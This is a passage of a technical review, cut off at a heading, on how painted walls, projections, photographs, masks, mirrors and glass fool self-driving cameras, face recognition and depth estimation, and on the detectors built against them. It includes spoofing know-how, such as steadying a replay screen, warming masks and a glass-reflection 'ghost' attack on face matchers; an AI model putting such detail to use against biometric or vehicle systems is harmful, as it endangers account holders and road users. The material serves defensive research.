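In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, put up a polystyrene foam wall across a road, with a picture on it of the road, sky and scenery behind. His Tesla Model Y went through it at 40 mph, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. A Lexus equipped by the LiDAR maker Luminar stopped in front of it. George (2025) reports in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* that both cars had stopped for a dummy child in an earlier test.

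Critics raised several objections:

- Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's basic system for keeping lane and speed, although his title asked about self-driving cars. Tesla sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still needs a supervising driver.
- He used more than one take, and Autopilot did not seem to be on in parts of the video.
- Luminar supplied the Lexus and promoted the video. One YouTuber alleged that it had paid Rober. Tangermann, in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, reports the allegation without evidence for it.

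Rober then published raw footage in which Autopilot switched off 17 frames before the impact. He said he had not touched the pedals and did not know why it switched off. Tangermann adds that regulators had earlier found Autopilot switching off just before crashes. The switch-off matters more for who was legally driving than for whether the system had detected the wall. If the footage ran at 30 frames per second, the car, travelling at 40 mph, was about 10 m from the wall when Autopilot switched off. A car needs about 20 m to stop from that speed, so a system that had recognised the wall would have been braking well before then.

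Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test twice within the same month, both times with FSD on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a truck held up the wall in the first test, so Paul had to brake by hand whenever the car did not. The second test compared two Model Ys, one with HW3 and one with HW4, which are successive generations of Tesla's cameras and onboard computer (Notebookcheck, *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test*).

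| Test | Car | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Tesla Model Y | Autopilot, cameras only | Drove through |
| Rober | Lexus | Luminar's, with LiDAR | Stopped |
| Paul, first | 2022 Model Y, HW3 | FSD 12.5, cameras only | Failed every run |
| Paul, first | 2025 Cybertruck, HW4 | FSD 13.2, cameras only | Stopped every run |
| Paul, second | 2022 Model Y, HW3 | FSD 12.6, cameras only | Failed all three runs |
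| Paul, second | 2024 Model Y, HW4 | FSD 13.2, cameras only | Stopped every run |

The older car failed by a wide margin. According to Thompson (2025), in *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot*, it detected the wall in one of the later runs only from less than a foot away, and on the last run Paul let it drive through.

The Cybertruck had an easier test. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* reports that Paul's picture was worse than Rober's and that the wall stood out more in the fading daylight. The second repeat kept the car model the same but changed the cameras, the computer and the software together. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, suggests that sharper cameras and software that processes their video at full resolution made the difference, but says this is not clear.

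Even a perfect record over so few runs doesn't rule out a high failure rate. A car that would hit the wall 60% of the time would still stop three times in a row in about one of every 16 sets of three runs. The runs also used the same wall and road in much the same light, so they are closer to one test repeated than to several tests. They show that a camera-only Tesla of the older generation could drive into a painted wall, and that a newer one could stop for one. They cannot give a failure rate for either, and they don't show how the newer cars would have done against Rober's better picture.

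The LiDAR result has stronger support than a single test by a company with a stake in the outcome, because paint barely affects the timing of a laser pulse. The Lexus would still have needed software that acted on the reading, and one stop is little evidence of how reliably the software does that.

Cameras on a moving car have a geometric cue as well. As the car goes from 40 m to 20 m from the wall, everything painted on the wall doubles in size in the image, whereas real trees 200 m away would grow by about 11%. The car can use its speed to turn that rate of growth into a distance. Stereo would also help, although it has trouble telling a distant flat figure from a solid one. The modest stereo pair from the first section would measure a disparity of 3 pixels for a wall at 40 m, including the horizon painted on it, and almost none for a real horizon. A network that judges depth from a single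 image is a worse choice, because it may mistake the painted scene for open space. Nobody outside Tesla seems to know whether the HW4 cars used motion, the edges of the wall or something else.

No regulator seems to have published a test of painted walls. The nearest official inquiry concerns poor visibility. In March 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million Teslas. It is examining whether FSD notices when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera view and warns the driver. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that this stage often comes just before a recall. These cases raise the same issue as painted walls, which is what a car can do when its only kind of sensor gives a wrong or empty picture, though none of them involved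 trickery.

The wall tests used software that is now out of date. Tesla has since begun sending FSD 14.3 to HW4 cars, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

A wall with a picture of open road on it and a projected image of a pedestrian require different braking rules. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, LiDAR will stop the car at the wall, but the camera will also stop it for the projection. Requiring two sensors to detect an obstacle prevents the false stop, but the car then hits the wall because the camera doesn't detect it.

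### Four networks that judge whether a sign is real

One way out of this dilemma is to keep letting any sensor trigger the brakes, but to check the camera's detections more carefully before acting on them. This helps only with phantoms, because a wall painted as road produces no detection to check.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues built a checker called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. They worried that a single network would learn the easiest clue, probably brightness, and fail when that clue was missing. So they trained four small networks, each of which receives a different part of the evidence about a detected sign:

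- *Context.* The area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out. The network judges whether a sign belongs there.
- *Surface.* The sign in full colour. Bricks or leaves showing through suggest a projection.
- *Light.* The brightness of each pixel. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one.
- *Depth.* The optical flow, which records how far each part of the image moves between frames. On a flat surface everything moves together, while in a solid scene near things move more than far ones.

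A fifth network takes the internal responses of the four, which carry more detail than a yes or no, and makes the decision.

The genuine signs came from dashcam footage of city streets at night, and the phantoms came from footage recorded while driving past projections on nine kinds of surface. On 5,108 test images, the committee caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a genuine sign. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Seven sign detectors on their own accepted between 81% and 99.7% of the phantoms. Adding the committee cut the attacks' average success rate to less than 1%. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

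The zero error rate on genuine signs needs careful interpretation, because the researchers set the threshold to produce it. Rejecting a genuine sign could mean that a car drives through a stop sign. Even if all 5,108 test images had been genuine, a result with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700, and a car passes a great many signs.

The researchers also attacked the committee with eight standard methods that had full access to the networks. The committee was more accurate than any single member by over 50% on average. The researchers argue that an attacker can control the projected pixels but not the wall behind them. For instance, a smooth wall fools the surface network, but a sign on a blank wall is in the wrong place. This argument is good for projections at night but weaker for a printed advertisement in daylight, which gives off no light of its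 own and has no bricks showing through. The depth network also gets the least information from signs, and the tests included no phantom pedestrians.

### Telling flat from solid with one moving camera

Levy and colleagues designed EyeDAS to check whether detected people, animals and vehicles, which have depth in real life, are real or just pictures. It takes two crops of a detected object, 200 milliseconds apart, and measures how much they differ. A picture on a billboard changes together with the background printed around it. A real pedestrian moves relative to the street behind, and the camera's autofocus sharpens one and blurs the other, so the two crops differ more.

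EyeDAS measures the difference between a picture and a real object in the map of blurred areas, overall sharpness, the balance between the two main groups of colours, and the edges. A small classifier combines the four measurements. It needs few training examples because it doesn't learn what a person or a car looks like.

The data were 2,000 objects from seven YouTube dashcam videos, filmed in seven cities. About 95% of the objects were solid, and the rest were pictures on billboards. The researchers trained the classifier on 220 objects and tested it on the others. Without EyeDAS, seven detectors reported between 71% and 100% of the pictures as real objects. With it, the share fell to 2.4%, and EyeDAS rejected no solid objects.

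The published percentages fit a test set with 42 flat objects, so 2.4% is one mistake, and the true rate could be as high as about 11%. The perfect score on solid objects is also less impressive than it looks, because Levy and colleagues report it at the threshold that lets every solid object in the test through. At the standard threshold, no flat object passed, but EyeDAS rejected about 55 (3.2%) of the real people, animals and vehicles. A manufacturer has to set the threshold before the car goes on the road, without knowing exactly which value will work best.

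All four measurements were necessary. When the threshold was set so that every solid object passed, each measurement used alone also let every flat object through. Three ordinary image classifiers, retrained on the same 220 examples, accepted at least 88% of the flat objects under the same condition.

EyeDAS transferred well between cities but less well between kinds of object. After training on New York and George Town, it accepted no flat objects as real in the five other cities. When the researchers trained it only on people and tested it on vehicles and animals, it accepted 24.9% of the flat ones at the lenient threshold and rejected 28.5% of the real ones at the standard threshold. Levy and colleagues still describe the method as independent of object type, which these figures hardly support.

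The EyeDAS researchers expect poor results in low light and at low resolution. EyeDAS can also fail when a solid object and its background are both still, because the two crops then look alike, as they would for a poster. The car's own movement normally creates enough change, and they argue that a stationary car is in no danger. That argument doesn't cover a stopped car that is about to pull away with someone standing in front of it.

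The EyeDAS experiments did not include an attacker who knew how the system worked. All the flat objects came from billboards that were not designed to deceive a car. A digital billboard could play a video of a pedestrian walking past a street, with the background shifting and the focus changing, and all four measurements would probably match those of a moving solid object.

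## Photographs, screens and masks shown to face recognition

Checking the owner's face on a phone is easier than judging a billboard from a car. The face is usually within a metre of the camera, the owner wants to be recognised, and a wrong refusal leads to a second attempt instead of an emergency stop. Researchers can therefore use cues that are hard to use on a road, and they have been testing combinations of them for longer than in any other setting.

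In a protected system, a matcher decides whether the face on camera and a stored face belong to the same person. A separate check, called face anti-spoofing, decides whether the face on camera is live. The matcher offers little protection against a photograph, because a good photograph of the owner closely resembles the stored face.

The international standard on the subject uses "presentation attack" for anything shown to a biometric sensor to interfere with the system. George, Mostaani and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network*, distinguish attackers who want to pass as a particular person from those who only want to avoid being recognised.

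### Two ways to be wrong

The standard defines two error rates for an anti-spoofing check: the share of attacks that it accepts as live, and the share of genuine presentations that it rejects. Many papers report only the average of the two, which can hide whether a check mostly accepts attacks or mostly rejects genuine users. The average is 33% for a check that accepts 66% of attacks and rejects no genuine users, but also for one that rejects 66% of genuine users and accepts no attacks.

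A stricter decision threshold lets in fewer spoofs but rejects more genuine faces, so a fair comparison has to hold one of these two error rates fixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *CASIA-SURF*, point out that a 1.6% attack acceptance rate is too high for payments. They prefer to set the threshold so that one spoof in 10,000 gets through, then count how many genuine faces the check still accepts.

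### What each cue catches

- *Micro-texture.* A printed photograph has ink dots and paper grain. A camera pointed at a screen often records moiré, the wavy bands that appear when the screen's pixel grid and the camera's do not line up. These traces get fainter as printers and screens improve.
- *Depth or disparity.* A sheet of paper or a tablet has no nose. At arm's length the relief of a face is easy to measure with two cameras.
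- *Near-infrared.* The camera lights the face with infrared and records what comes back. Skin, paper and plastic reflect it differently, and most screens give off very little of it, so the face on a screen tends to disappear.
- *Thermal infrared.* A thermal camera records heat, which a mask or a photograph usually lacks.
- *Motion.* When a head moves sideways, the nose shifts further in the image than the ears do, because it is nearer the camera.

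The motion cue has a weakness that follows from its geometry. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting temporal and depth information for multi-frame face anti-spoofing*, worked out what software would infer from the shifts of different facial points. If someone slides a print sideways, every point shifts equally and the face comes out flat. But a video of a moving person already contains the right shifts, and a screen that holds still replays them faithfully. Take two facial points at depths d₁ and d₂ behind the nearest one. If the screen itself moves by Δv between frames, the software measures

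d₁/d₂ × [ fΔx + (z + d₂)Δv ] / [ fΔx + (z + d₁)Δv ]

where the true answer is d₁/d₂. Here f is the focal length of the camera that recorded the video, scaled to the size of the displayed picture, z is the distance from that camera to the nearest facial point, and Δx is how far the face moved.

Wang and colleagues consider a perfectly steady replay almost impossible and expect the shaking to reveal the spoof. The formula suggests that shaking can change the measured ratio only slightly. Suppose the attacker filmed the victim from 0.5 m and shows the video life-size, and the two points are 5 cm and 10 cm behind the tip of the nose. If the face moves 10 mm while the screen moves 1 mm the same way, the measured ratio is 0.505 instead of 0.500. A larger shake in the opposite direction distorts the ratio much more, but an attacker can reduce shaking by putting the tablet on a stand.

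### Finding flatness with two cameras

Two cameras take their pictures at the same moment, so a replayed movement doesn't help the attacker. Song, Zhao and Lin (2018), in *Face Spoofing Detection by Fusing Binocular Depth and Spatial Pyramid Coding Micro-Texture*, built a check from two ordinary webcams:

1. Calibrate the cameras, photograph the face with both, and find the same 68 landmarks (points round the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw) in each picture.
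2. Calculate the depth of each landmark from its two positions, then subtract the average depth, so that only the relief remains.
3. Fit the landmarks to a template face, which is the average of 20 image pairs from five people. The fit finds the scale s, rotation R and shift t that minimise the sum, over all landmarks, of |Tⱼ − (sRpⱼ + t)|², where pⱼ is a landmark and Tⱼ is its counterpart on the template.
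4. Keep the 20 landmarks that fit best, use them to compute a new fit, and repeat for 20 rounds.
5. Pass the 68 fitted depths to a classifier trained on real and fake faces.
6. Calculate a separate texture score from one of the pictures by comparing each pixel with its neighbours and counting the patterns that result. Combine the two scores.

The fit is there to cancel the effect of a head that is turned or off-centre, and it leaves a flat sheet flat.

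The test data were 6,000 image pairs. Half showed 15 real people, and half showed 30 fakes: 20 faces on plain paper, five on photographic paper and five on an iPad. The researchers moved and rotated the fakes and bent the paper ones. Raw depth classified 85.3% of the test pairs correctly, and fitting to the template raised this to 92.7%. Texture alone reached 94.9%, and combining it with depth reached 99.0%. The combination works because depth is weak against anything shaped much like a face, while texture is weak under harsh lighting and against high-quality prints.

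The 99% probably overstates the system's accuracy. Song and colleagues trained on 3,200 of the pairs and tested on the rest, but did not say whether the same people and the same 30 fakes appeared in both sets. If they did, the classifier could have learned to recognise particular prints.

Livne, Aviv and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Depth in State-Of-The-Art Face Authentication?*, give a network the raw pictures from two cameras 30 mm apart instead of calculating depth. Face recognition software normally crops each picture to the face, and two centred crops no longer show how far the face shifted between the pictures. The network therefore also receives each pixel's row and column in the original picture.

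The most interesting part is how they made the spoofs for training. They photographed none. They took images of real faces, placed each one on an imaginary flat sheet at a plausible distance, tilted the sheet by up to 20° in each direction, and calculated what the two cameras would see. The network then had to separate these from real stereo pictures. In the test, on real paper and real screens, the results were:

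| What the cameras saw | Stereo images | Classified correctly | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed faces | 510 | 99.8% | 1 |
| Faces on TV and laptop screens | 446 | 96.2% | 17 |
| Real people | 3,580 | 97.2% | 100 |

The simulated sheets had no paper grain, glare or visible edges, so the network can't have learned to use them. It very likely learned to detect flatness, which is good evidence that the geometric cue works by itself at this range. The difference in disparity between nose and ears, 40 pixels in the first section's example, would still be about 10 pixels with cameras this close together.

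However, every training sheet was flat, and Livne and colleagues do not report a test with bent paper. Tura Vecino, Cobos and Salembier (2020), in *Low cost enhanced security face recognition with stereo cameras*, found that prints are harder to tell from faces when someone tilts or folds the paper in several directions. Their cheaper system, which classifies a depth map of the face, was about 82% accurate on its validation data.

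Reflections caused more trouble because a shiny spot appears in a different place to each camera, so the matching algorithm pairs up the wrong points. In two well-lit scenes with plain backgrounds and no reflections, the system gave printed faces a "live" score of 0.13 to 0.26. In a room full of reflections, the scores rose to 0.36 and 0.43. These were still below the threshold of 0.61, and no print got through, though there were only eight. Because of the poor lighting in that room, the system also failed to recognise either of the two registered people.

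### How much each sensor contributes

CASIA-SURF and WMCA (George et al.) are two of the main benchmarks that use several sensors. Both used an Intel RealSense SR300 camera, which records depth, colour and near-infrared. WMCA also used a thermal camera.

The spoofs in CASIA-SURF are paper prints. Each of its 1,000 people holds up a print of their own face, flat or curved, with holes cut for the eyes and sometimes the nose and mouth, so that parts of the real face show through. WMCA has 72 people but more than 80 different props, including prints, tablets, mannequin heads, plastic and silicone masks, and joke glasses with eyes printed on them. The researchers warmed the masks and mannequins with a blower to make them harder to detect with the thermal camera.

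The table shows the share of attacks that each network accepted. The share of genuine faces refused was 1.6% or less in every row.

| Cues given to the network | CASIA-SURF | WMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (greyscale in WMCA) | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Near-infrared | 38.6% | 5.0% |
| Depth | 6.0% | 11.8% |
| Thermal | not recorded | 3.1% |
| Colour, depth and near-infrared | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| All four | not recorded | 0.6% |

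Ordinary camera images do worst in both columns, but the 65.7% partly reflects the network, which George and colleagues designed for several inputs and did not tune for one. On the same data, an existing network made for colour images accepted 17.2% of attacks but refused 5.7% of genuine faces.

Near-infrared does poorly on CASIA-SURF and well on the other benchmark, probably because the spoofs differ, since the camera can't be the reason. Zhang and colleagues left video replays out of CASIA-SURF because screens came out black in the depth images and would have been too easy to detect. This removed a kind of spoof that near-infrared catches well and left paper with real skin showing through it. They attribute the black images to the screens' uniform depth, but paper is flat too. The glass may instead have reflected the depth sensor's light away from the sensor.

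On the CASIA-SURF dataset, adding colour to depth and near-infrared barely changes the share of attacks accepted, which falls from 2.0% to 1.9%. Colour helps more when the threshold is strict enough to let through only one spoof in 10,000. At that threshold, depth and near-infrared together accept 81.2% of genuine images, all three accept 92.4%, and colour alone accepts 14.6%. Even with all three, the system would reject about one genuine image in 13, though a larger network reduced that to one in 21.

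By the same strict measure, flat prints with holes for both the eyes and nose were the hardest to detect. With all three cues, the network accepted 94.4% of genuine faces when the spoofs were flat prints with eye holes, 92.9% when the prints were curved, and 86.4% when they were flat but had a nose hole as well. A real nose poking through the paper restores the relief that a depth sensor detects.

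### Unfamiliar spoofs and unfamiliar cameras

All of these networks had seen similar spoofs in training, but attackers have no reason to use only those. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, separate two problems that tend to occur together. The pictures can look different because the camera, lighting or background has changed, and the spoof can be of a new kind.

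WMCA includes a test for new kinds of spoof, in which George and colleagues removed one category at a time from training and measured how often the four-sensor network accepted it. The network accepted no prints, paper masks, mannequin heads or tablet replays, but it accepted 0.6% of rigid masks and 5.0% of silicone masks. These results are encouraging and fairly easy to explain. Prints and tablets are both flat, so a network that has learned to reject one will usually reject the other, and a network trained on silicone masks can easily reject a mannequin head.

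The joke glasses were the exception, and the network accepted 84% of them. They cover a small part of a live, warm, solid face, and they look like ordinary spectacles to most of the sensors. More sensors don't help much when most of the face is real. After training on the glasses, the network caught about 91% of them.

Images from new cameras are a separate difficulty. *CASIA-SURF* reports that a network first trained on its images had an average error of 37.3% on an older set of colour videos, where guessing would give 50%. Depth sensors don't remove this problem, because they differ from each other too. *A Dataset and Benchmark Towards Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing Under Surveillance Scenarios* (2021) criticises CASIA-SURF for ignoring changes of camera and supplies images from two cameras that measure depth in different ways.

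Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DADM*, argue that adding sensors can make spoof detection work less well in new conditions, because each sensor's data changes in its own way and these changes can outweigh the benefit of the extra information. They also note that the most useful sensor depends on the spoof, so a fixed way of combining sensors will sometimes give weight to the wrong one. For each pair of cues, their network calculates which regions of the face look reliable and gives the others less weight.

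### Models that combine pictures and language

Since 2023, much of the work on new conditions has used vision-language models, which are trained on far more varied images than any anti-spoofing dataset contains. Nearly all of this work uses ordinary photographs without depth or infrared data, so the gains come from better use of appearance.

An early system, FLIP, matched face images against written descriptions of real and fake faces. *Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) introduced I-FAS, in which a multimodal language model gives a verdict and a one-sentence explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, argue that such explanations draw the model towards obvious signs, like the edge of a mask, and away from fine detail that these models detect poorly. Their system, TAR-FAS, makes a first guess and then calls image-processing tools to zoom in,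 extract the micro-texture, trace edges, or look for the regular frequencies that screens and printers leave behind. Training rewarded the model for correct answers, with an extra reward for reaching them using a variety of tools.

Each system was trained on a single dataset and tested on eleven others, which used different cameras and, in some cases, kinds of mask that were not in its training data. The table gives the average of the two error rates.

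| System | All eleven datasets | HiFiMask (realistic masks) | WMCA | SiW (prints and replays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 18.7% | 28.3% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| I-FAS | 11.3% | 28.2% | 20.1% | 4.0% |
| TAR-FAS | 7.5% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 8.4% |

With only the zoom tool, TAR-FAS had an average error of 10.6%, so the old hand-designed texture and edge filters account for a good part of the improvement. The improvement isn't universal, as the last column shows. An average error of 7.5% is far too high for protecting a bank account without other checks.

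Two other projects aim to train with less data. Jiang, Li and colleagues train on real faces only. Their method learns a set of text-like descriptions of possible spoofs, pushes them away from the real faces and from one another, and keeps them close to a language model's existing knowledge of spoofing. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-MFAD*, instead rely on careful labels. They marked the suspicious regions in 1,000 images for each of 16 kinds of attack, including digital face swaps, and trained models small enough to run on a local device, which keeps the face data there. They report 40% to 50% less error than earlier systems on familiar data, using about half of the images. They also noticed a trade-off between resisting adversarial changes to the image and performing well in new conditions.

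### Masks

A mask is shaped like a face, so it will pass a check for flatness. Yang and colleagues give masks as their example of a spoof that depth may not defend against. HiFiMask, a dataset of realistic masks, was also the hardest of the eleven datasets for TAR-FAS, so better texture analysis doesn't yet solve the problem either.

Sensors that respond to the material do better. In WMCA, a detector using only thermal images missed 3.1% of all attacks, although many of the masks had been warmed with a blower. The four-sensor network missed no masks of any kind once it had trained on similar ones. An attacker could probably warm a mask more convincingly, for instance by wearing a thin one until the skin heats it evenly. But the mask would also have to look like skin in near-infrared and in colour, and such a mask is harder to make than a good photograph.

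### A face reflected in glass

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) describes another attack, based on Pepper's ghost, an old stage trick in which an angled sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a ghost seems to stand on the stage. The attack places the glass at 45° between a phone camera and the "attacker", with a tablet on the table below the glass showing the face of the person to be impersonated. The glass reflects about 9% of the tablet's light into the camera and lets through about 91% of the light from the attacker's face. If the tablet is ten times as bright as the face, the two contribute almost equally to the picture, and the camera records a blend of the two faces.

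The attack costs little and needs no knowledge of the software. The researchers tried it with 100 identities on three kinds of program, all working from ordinary colour images:

- *Matchers.* With the threshold set so that 1% of pairs of different people match by mistake, the most easily fooled of five matchers took the blend for the intended person in 7.3% of frames. Two never did. But a camera at a door looks at many frames, and in 27 of the 100 videos that matcher accepted at least one.
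- *Morph detectors*, which look for two faces blended into one picture. Four of these passed between 16% and 61% of the frames.
- *Anti-spoofing models.* Three of these accepted between 80% and 96% of the frames when the ghost was strong.

The last result sounds the worst but is the least informative. To make the experiment repeatable, Fitzsimmons and Czajka used no live people. The attacker's face was a photograph on a laptop screen, which is a standard spoof, and the three models accepted 90% to 95% of those photographs before any ghost appeared. A strong ghost made two of the three models slightly less likely to accept them. The test therefore shows that these models usually fail to detect screens, but not how they would treat a living person behind the glass. The researchers expect the same outcome with people, but nobody has tested this.

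They did not test a depth or infrared camera either. A depth camera that works by infrared would probably correctly detect the attacker's solid, moving face through the glass. The attack might still succeed, because the matcher would be using a colour picture with someone else's features mixed into it. Depth and warmth are evidence that a person is present, but they do not identify the person.

A system that also uses geometry to identify people might be harder to fool. The stereo network of Livne and colleagues does this to some extent. At a threshold of one false match in a million, it failed to recognise the right person 3.8% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the same kind of network with a single camera. If a stereo pair viewed the ghost, though, the reflected tablet would have the disparity of a flat upright picture and the attacker's own face would have the disparity of a face, and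 both would occupy the same pixels. No one has measured which of the two the stereo matching algorithm would follow.

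## Pictures, screens and mirrors that mislead depth estimation

Depth protects a recogniser only if the picture that fools the recogniser does not also mislead the depth estimate. A face check with two cameras rejects a photograph because the cameras measure it as flat. A monocular network, which estimates depth from a single camera's image, may instead assign a convincing photograph the depth of a real face, including a protruding nose.

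### How a flat picture gets depth

Monocular networks can learn to use an object's height in the image as a depth cue. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) derives that, for a camera with focal length f at height H above level ground, a point on the ground at distance Z appears fH/Z pixels below the horizon. With H = 1.4 m and f = 1000 pixels, a person's feet are 140 pixels below the horizon at 10 m and 70 pixels below it at 20 m. A mural of a street can reproduce this layout exactly, so the cue gives the same distances for the mural as for the street. A mural can also reproduce shading and converging lines, so those cues can mislead a network in the same way.

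The latest depth networks train on tens of millions of images, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). This helps them in unfamiliar places, but they still have to give the same depth to two scenes that produce identical pixels.

Many of these networks also predict only relative distances. Researchers convert the output p to disparity as s × p + t, choosing s and t to fit known distances in the scene. A user with a single camera does not have those distances, so their error may be larger than the published one.

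### Why mirrors and glass mislead stereo

Stereo matching easily finds the distance to an ordinary printed picture, because every detail looks the same to both cameras and lies on the paper. Patterns computed to break the matching are an exception. Stereo also has trouble when light does not come straight from the nearest surface.

Suppose a mirror hangs 2 m from a pair of stereo cameras and reflects a lamp that stands 3 m in front of it. The light reaches both cameras as if the lamp were 3 m behind the mirror. The matching algorithm correctly pairs the two images of the lamp, so the calculated depth is 5 m. With a focal length of 1000 pixels and a 12 cm baseline, the disparity is 24 pixels instead of the 60 expected for the mirror's surface. More accurate matching would not help. Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024) write in *Stereo Anywhere* that stereo treats the mirror as a window into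 another environment.

A glass door mixes light from its own surface with light from the room behind, so one pixel has two valid distances. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *One Scene, Two Depths* that ultrasound can return the distance of the glass, while LiDAR may pass through it. A monocular network trained on labels from such sensors learns to predict the distance of whichever surface its training data favoured.

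Xu and colleagues tested depth networks on 3,161 photographs of glass. They marked two points in each and recorded which was nearer on the glass and which was nearer in the scene behind. The two orders were opposite in 1,378 photographs, so a single depth map could be right about both surfaces in at most 56.4% of the set. Some leading networks tended to give the depth of the glass, and others the depth of the scene behind. Some switched surfaces when given a version of the photograph reduced to its fine detail. For the best network, the depth maps from the original and reduced photographs were together right about both surfaces 75.5% of the time. That network can therefore give the depth of either surface, but users need labelled examples to tell which map shows which surface.

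Comparing monocular depth with stereo is thus a weak check on mirrors. Both can report the reflected room, and then no alarm goes off.

### Monocular, multi-view and stereo models on the same illusions

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, built a dataset with five kinds of illusion: scenes painted on walls or floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors. The 178,912 training frames cover all five, but the 617 real test frames, from 72 scenes, include only paintings, pictures and screens. The researchers photographed the test scenes with a stereo camera and measured the true distances with a LiDAR depth camera fixed beside it.

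The training frames came mostly from web videos, which have no measured depth. Yao and colleagues estimated it with the monocular network Depth Anything V2, which got the illusions completely wrong, and then repaired the result. They marked a patch of real wall or floor next to each illusion, fitted a plane to its disparities, and extended the plane across the illusion. This works without knowing anything about the camera. A plane satisfies aX + bY + cZ = e, and dividing by Z gives

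aX/Z + bY/Z + c = e/Z.

X/Z and Y/Z are image positions up to a constant, and 1/Z is proportional to disparity, so the disparity of a flat surface always changes linearly across the image.

The table shows results on the real test frames. The relative error is the average depth error as a share of the true distance.

| Model | Input | Average disparity error (pixels) | Pixels off by more than 3 | Relative depth error |
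|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.81 | 43% | 14% |
| Depth Pro, fitted to the true depth | One image | 4.36 | 35% | 9% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 6.74 | 45% | 25% |
| VGGT | Several views | 6.16 | 45% | 13% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 1.62 | 13% | 4% |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 1.58 | 13% | 3% |
| Yao and colleagues' fused model | Stereo pair and monocular depth | 1.77 | 16% | 3% |

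Surprisingly, the multi-view networks DUSt3R and VGGT did no better than the monocular networks, even though they can compare views. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong monocular bias. Similarly, the fused classifier stayed vulnerable to a colour patch although its depth input was correct.

The stereo models are probably somewhat better than the table suggests. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Ul Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the benchmark and found that, for one group of pictures of monitors, the published reference disparity places the screen about 2.9 pixels nearer than the benchmark's own stereo images do. The offset is the same for the still frame as for the moving video, so timing can't explain it. A perfect stereo model would be scored as almost 3 pixels wrong on those screens.

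### Choosing between depth sources by material

Stereo handles pictures and has trouble with glass and mirrors, while monocular networks have the opposite strengths, at least in part. Yao and colleagues' fused model tries to choose the better source for each part of the image:

1. One branch computes disparity from the stereo pair, and another runs Depth Anything V2 on the left image.
2. A vision-language model receives the image and both depth maps, along with a question: are there transparent or reflective objects, and where are their corners? The question concerns only materials that break stereo, because the textures that fool monocular networks are too varied to describe.
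3. An image-generating network turns the language model's internal features into a map of how far to trust stereo at each point. In training, the correct answer is whether stereo was in fact right there.
4. The system stretches and shifts the monocular depth to agree with stereo, relying on the trusted areas, and a final network merges the two.

This gained nothing on pictures and screens, as the table shows, but it helped on Booster, a set of indoor photographs with many shiny and transparent objects. In the transparent regions, a stereo-only version of the model was off by more than 2 on 80% of pixels. Merging in monocular depth without the language model reduced this to 70%, and the full system reduced it to 57%, which is still more than half.

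A language model may not be necessary. Stereo Anywhere, by Bartolomei and colleagues, runs the monocular network on both images and uses the resulting surface directions as a second source of candidate matches. In training, the researchers randomly corrupted one source or the other so that the network learned to switch between them. To handle mirrors, the system discards matches that lie behind the surface wherever a reliable monocular estimate is nearer than the stereo one. On Booster, its estimates were off by more than 2 pixels at 9.0% of all pixels, compared with 17.8% for RAFT-Stereo. Yao and colleagues' model scored 13.8% in their own test, where RAFT-Stereo scored 17.6%. The two tests may differ in detail, but RAFT-Stereo's scores were nearly equal in both, which suggests that the simpler system does at least as well.

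Adding monocular depth to a stereo system could let pictures mislead it. Bartolomei and colleagues tested this with MonoTrap, 26 scenes containing flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like transparent surfaces with things behind them. The monocular model, Depth Anything V2, had a relative error of 53%, or 28% when the researchers fitted its scale in a way that ignores outliers. The stereo model RAFT-Stereo had an error of 5.0%. Stereo Anywhere, which combines stereo and monocular depth, had an error of 3.5%, so the fused system avoided the monocular model's large errors.

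The patterns Yao and colleagues describe all look deeper than the wall. A chalk drawing of a cube rising from the pavement might be harder, because the monocular estimate would be nearer than the stereo one, as it is for a mirror. Asking the language model about materials could have a similar weakness. If someone paints a scene inside a realistic window frame, the model may report glass and shift trust to the monocular depth, which the painting fools. Yao and colleagues did not test pictures made to cause this error.

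Other fusion systems have similarly mixed results. *MonSter++* (2025) had 57% fewer bad pixels than an earlier stereo model on the reflective parts of a set of road scenes. The method in *Diving into the Fusion of Monocular Priors for Generalized Stereo Matching* (2025) still fails on glass doors and windows where both the glass and the scene behind it are prominent, because noisy stereo readings make it hard to find the right scale for the monocular depth.

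### Street art and murals

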